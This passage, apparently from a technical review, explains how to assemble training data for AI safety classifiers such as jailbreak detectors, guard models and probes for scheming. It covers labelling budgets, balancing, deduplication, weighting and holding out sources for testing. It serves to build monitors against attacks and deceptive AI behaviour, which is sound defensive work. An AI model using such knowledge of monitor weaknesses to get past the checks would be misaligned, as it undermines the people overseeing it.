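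The largest gains also came from models that are given the rule along with the input. Wang, Mishra and colleagues' model is given instructions for each task, and Braccaioli and colleagues' model is given labelled examples of each class. Two training tasks can then have different correct answers for similar inputs without contradicting each other. X-ray classifiers and most safety probes aren't given the rule, so they have to apply the same one to every source. If sources differ in labelling or in how common the positive class is, these models can learn to recognise the source instead.

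The quality of each source also matters. Nguyen and colleagues found that models trained on a mixture were less robust than models trained on the better source alone, even though neither source introduced an obvious shortcut. A team can check for this by training a small classifier on each candidate source and testing it on several others. Nguyen and colleagues also found that averaging the outputs of models trained on separate sources predicted the robustness of a model trained on the mixture. Activation probes take little computation to train, so a team could use such averages to screen many combinations of sources, although nobody has shown that this prediction works for probes.

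### Spending a labelling budget

Suppose a team has 10 sources with 500 labelled prompts each, and the correlation r between prompts from the same source is 0.05. The formula for effective sample size gives 5,000 / (1 + 499 × 0.05), or about 193 independent examples.

| Choice | New labels | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the current dataset | 0 | 193 |
| Double every source to 1,000 | 5,000 | 196 |
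| Add two new sources of 500 | 1,000 | 231 |

Doubling the dataset achieves almost nothing because 10 sources have a ceiling of 10 / 0.05 = 200. Adding two sources raises the ceiling to 240. Guard models showed a similar levelling-off in *PSRT* (2025), which trained them on 2,500 to 40,000 examples drawn at random from GuardReasoner's training data, a combination of four datasets. The larger sets brought no significant improvement, and the paper concluded that 2,500 or 5,000 examples were generally enough.

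A new source has costs beyond its labels, however. Someone has to find it, check its licence, convert its format and reconcile its labelling rules. Let F be this fixed cost and c the cost of one label. With K sources of n examples, the team spends K(F + cn), and the variance of the estimated average is proportional to (1 + (n − 1)r) / (Kn). Minimising the variance for a given budget gives

n = √[(F / c) × (1 − r) / r].

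At r = 0.05, a source that costs as much to set up as 100 labels should supply about 44 examples. If setup costs as much as 1,000 labels, the source should supply about 138. Collecting 500 examples per source makes sense only if setup costs as much as about 13,000 labels. The next table applies the 1,000-label case to a team whose total budget equals the cost of 20,000 labels.

| Sources | Examples per source | Total examples | Effective sample size |
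|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4,000 | 16,000 | 80 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 196 |
| 16 | 250 | 4,000 | 297 |
| 18 | 111 | 1,998 | 307 |
| 19 | 52 | 988 | 278 |

The team gets the most from 18 sources with about 2,000 examples in total. Nineteen sources would leave too little money for labels.

The fixed cost of setting up a new source can make enlarging old sources better value than adding new ones, but how high that cost must be depends on the size of the old sources. In the first example, where each source has 500 prompts, doubling them all is better value only if setting up a new source costs more than about 26,000 labels. With 10 sources of only 10 prompts each, doubling them all would raise the effective sample size from 69 to 103 for 100 labels. That would be better value than adding a new source of 10 prompts if setting it up cost more than about 11 labels.

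Copying can reverse the choice too. Imagine that the two new sources of 500 took their prompts from two of the original 10. The dataset would have 12 names but only 10 origins, two of which would supply 1,000 prompts each. For origins of unequal size nₖ and total size N, the formula becomes

effective sample size = N² / Σ nₖ(1 + (nₖ − 1)r),

which gives 175. The team would have paid for 1,000 more labels and reduced the effective sample size from 193, because two origins now have twice the influence of the others. Giving every origin equal weight would bring it back to 193.

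These figures depend on a guessed value of r and on the formula's other assumptions. They are most useful for ruling out poor choices, such as doubling the number of examples from 10 large sources when the budget would cover two new sources.

### Both labels in every source

The X-ray results suggest that each source should contain safe and unsafe examples in similar proportions. Balancing the combined dataset is not enough, because each source could still contain only one class.

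Discarding examples to balance a dataset can greatly reduce recall. Neves and colleagues trained one version of their GuardNet jailbreak detector on equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts by dropping part of the larger class. Precision rose by 0.034, but recall fell by 0.41. Collecting or writing examples of whichever class each source lacks avoids this loss.

In Wu and Wei's minimal pairs for jailbreaks, the same refusal follows both requests, so a probe cannot use the reply to tell which request was harmful. The evidence that minimal pairs improve transfer is indirect, because Wu and Wei did not compare a probe trained on pairs with one trained on ordinary data from the same sources. Marks and Tegmark's negated statements improved truthfulness probes on other datasets, which also suggests that pairs help with transfer.

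Harmless prompts that only loosely match attacks take less work to produce than close matches. Neves and colleagues added harmless prompts that share the structure of attacks, including short commands, requests for JSON output, and innocent role-play. A team whose unsafe examples are all role-play jailbreaks could also collect harmless role-play prompts from ordinary users.

### Labels, duplicates and provenance

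Sources also need to share one labelling policy, or the input has to state which policy applies. If two datasets label similar content differently, adding more data in the same proportions won't resolve the conflict. Relabelling everything is expensive, so a team can start by relabelling a few hundred examples from each source and checking where annotators disagree with the original labels. For Super-NaturalInstructions, one or two experts reviewed each task, usually over four to six rounds, and crowdworkers then commented on whether the instructions were clear.

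The next step is to check for duplicates. Wang, Mishra and colleagues used an automatic test to reject tasks with repeated examples. They also removed every training task that came from the same dataset as a test task. Text matching would miss some of this overlap, because two tasks can use the same dataset without sharing a sentence.

Braccaioli and colleagues looked for overlap in meaning between Meta-Album and ImageNet, a much larger image dataset. They compared class names, first by exact match and then by the similarity of their embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning. The overlap was large for animals. A model trained on ImageNet averaged 94.9% on the large-animal datasets, compared with 70.9% for the model trained on the other Meta-Album domains. On plant diseases, which ImageNet hardly covers, the ImageNet model averaged 65.0% and the Meta-Album model 74.7%. Comparing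 embeddings of whole prompts could similarly reveal when two safety datasets contain the same jailbreak in different words.

The same problem can affect a detector's published score. Neves and colleagues report that ProtectAI v2 had a perfect F1 on their 50-prompt test, which overlaps with public data, but an F1 of 0 on 200 prompts from the JBB-Behaviors benchmark. They attribute the difference to memorisation. Different label definitions may also be responsible, because JBB-Behaviors tests for harmful requests and ProtectAI v2 is designed to detect prompt injections. The detector still ranked the JBB-Behaviors prompts slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.600), so its threshold was partly responsible for the F1 of 0.

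A record of each source makes these checks possible. The record should list at least who wrote the text, who labelled it and under which policy, how many examples have each label, which earlier datasets the source draws on, and what its licence allows. Neves and colleagues discovered licence problems only after several rounds of training, and dropping the affected sources made their detector worse. They also had to exclude one version of their detector from comparisons because they could not establish how they had produced it.

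Papers on guard models document their sources in varying detail. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) names five datasets and notes that one, HarmBench, has no safe examples. It also states that four of the five were used for both training and testing, so readers can see that the results on those four measure performance on familiar sources. Wu and Wei trace their research data to 31 collections of harmful requests, four moderation datasets, 257 public jailbreak templates and three agent benchmarks. Such records stay useful because a team has to retrain its probes for every new language model but can reuse the texts and labels.

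When developers do not disclose a model's training data, outsiders cannot tell which sources are new to it. Wang, Mishra and colleagues used InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, as a baseline and warned that its undisclosed training data might overlap with their test tasks.

### Caps and weights

Without limits, the largest source has the most influence on training. Neves and colleagues cap each source at 8,000 examples and set minimum quotas for important types of attack. Wang, Mishra and colleagues cap each task at 6,500 examples. A cap has little effect on performance if performance levels off well before the cap is reached. In Wang, Mishra and colleagues' experiments, it levelled off at 64 examples per task.

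Sampling weights adjust the balance further. Neves and colleagues give each example a weight of 1/√n, where n is the size of its source, so a source's share of draws is proportional to n × 1/√n = √n. For sources of 8,000 and 500 examples, the square roots are about 89.4 and 22.4, which gives shares of 80% and 20%. The table compares this weighting with two alternatives. Its last column shows the average number of times each example from the small source would appear in 8,500 draws.

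| Weight per example | Large source | Small source | Repeats in small source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 94% | 6% | 1 |
| 1/√n | 80% | 20% | 3.4 |
| 1/n | 50% | 50% | 8.5 |

Judged by effective sample size, giving each source an equal share is close to ideal. At r = 0.05, the two sources together are equivalent to about 22 independent examples if every example has equal weight, 29 if examples are weighted by 1/√n, and 39 if they are weighted by 1/n, which gives the sources equal shares. In Fomin's experiments on jailbreak probes, however, both the 1/√n and 1/n weightings slightly lowered scores on held-out datasets. Small datasets may be noisier or less typical than large ones, and repeating their examples makes a classifier more likely to memorise them. Neves and colleagues do not report a comparison that isolates the effect of their rule. The 1/√n weighting is therefore a reasonable starting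 compromise, though a team with trusted examples of its target could learn the weights instead.

Large sources can still dominate the mix unless sampling adjusts for size. In the largest version of Meta-Album, one dataset has over 138,000 images while others have fewer than 3,000. Braccaioli and colleagues sampled datasets in proportion to their size, which may be why accuracy on large animals fell by about four points when they switched to that version, despite the extra images.

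### Whether one generator is one source

Synthetic examples are easy to produce, so a dataset can gain examples faster than it gains sources. Text from one language model can count as one source for some features and several for others. For example, Claude rewrote the requests in Wu and Wei's general-harm dataset, and the original requests came from 31 public collections. The dataset therefore has up to 31 sources for the kinds of harm it covers but only one for wording. A probe trained on it might handle unfamiliar subjects well but struggle with the way real users write.

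The fake-image experiments suggest counting sources conservatively. Each of the 20 ProGAN models was trained on different pictures, but all left traces that a detector could learn, and a detector trained on another generator's traces gave very different results. Changing the topic in a prompt to one language model is a smaller difference than training a new ProGAN model, so a careful team would treat all of that language model's text as one source unless tests on human-written data show otherwise. Another reason for caution is that more text from a single generator sometimes made Checkervarty's probes worse on real conversations.

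Using the same generator for both labels is also important. If a language model writes the attacks and people write the harmless prompts, a classifier can learn to detect machine-written text. Wu and Wei avoid this by having Claude write both halves of each harm pair.

Using several methods to produce synthetic data may help. *SingGuard-NSFA* compares guard models trained on newly generated data, on augmented data and on both. The models trained on both generalised best across three benchmarks. The combined set was also larger than either part, so the improvement may not come from variety alone.

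### Reserving whole sources for testing

A random test split hides source shortcuts, so a team needs to keep some sources out of training entirely. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) uses a simple version of this design, training three versions of a guard model, each on one of three public datasets, and testing them across the datasets. Each version learned to imitate a teacher, an existing model trained on the same dataset. A teacher trained on all three could have passed on information about the test sources.

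A team should reserve more than one source for testing. Nguyen and colleagues recommend several robustness tests because their training sources ranked differently on each, and results for safety classifiers vary just as much. Feng and colleagues, for example, found that adding other types of failure to the training data consistently improved detection of scheming but barely changed or worsened detection of some other types. An average over test sources would hide this difference, so the team should report the result for each source separately.

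Choosing a classifier's threshold requires a data source reserved for that purpose. GuardNet did best with a threshold of 0.65 on the 50-prompt test but 0.80 on JBB-Behaviors. Neves and colleagues warn against tuning a threshold on the final test set because this makes the result look better than it would be in use.

Reserving sources can greatly reduce a small team's training data. If a team has 12 sources and keeps two for choosing thresholds and other settings and two for the final test, eight remain for training. At r = 0.05 and 500 examples per source, this lowers the effective sample size from 231 to 154. The team can recover much of the loss by running the final test once, recording the result, and then training the deployed classifier on all the sources except those used to set the threshold. However, the recorded score then applies to a classifier trained on less data than the deployed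 one, and the team has no unused source left to check whether the added sources made the classifier worse.
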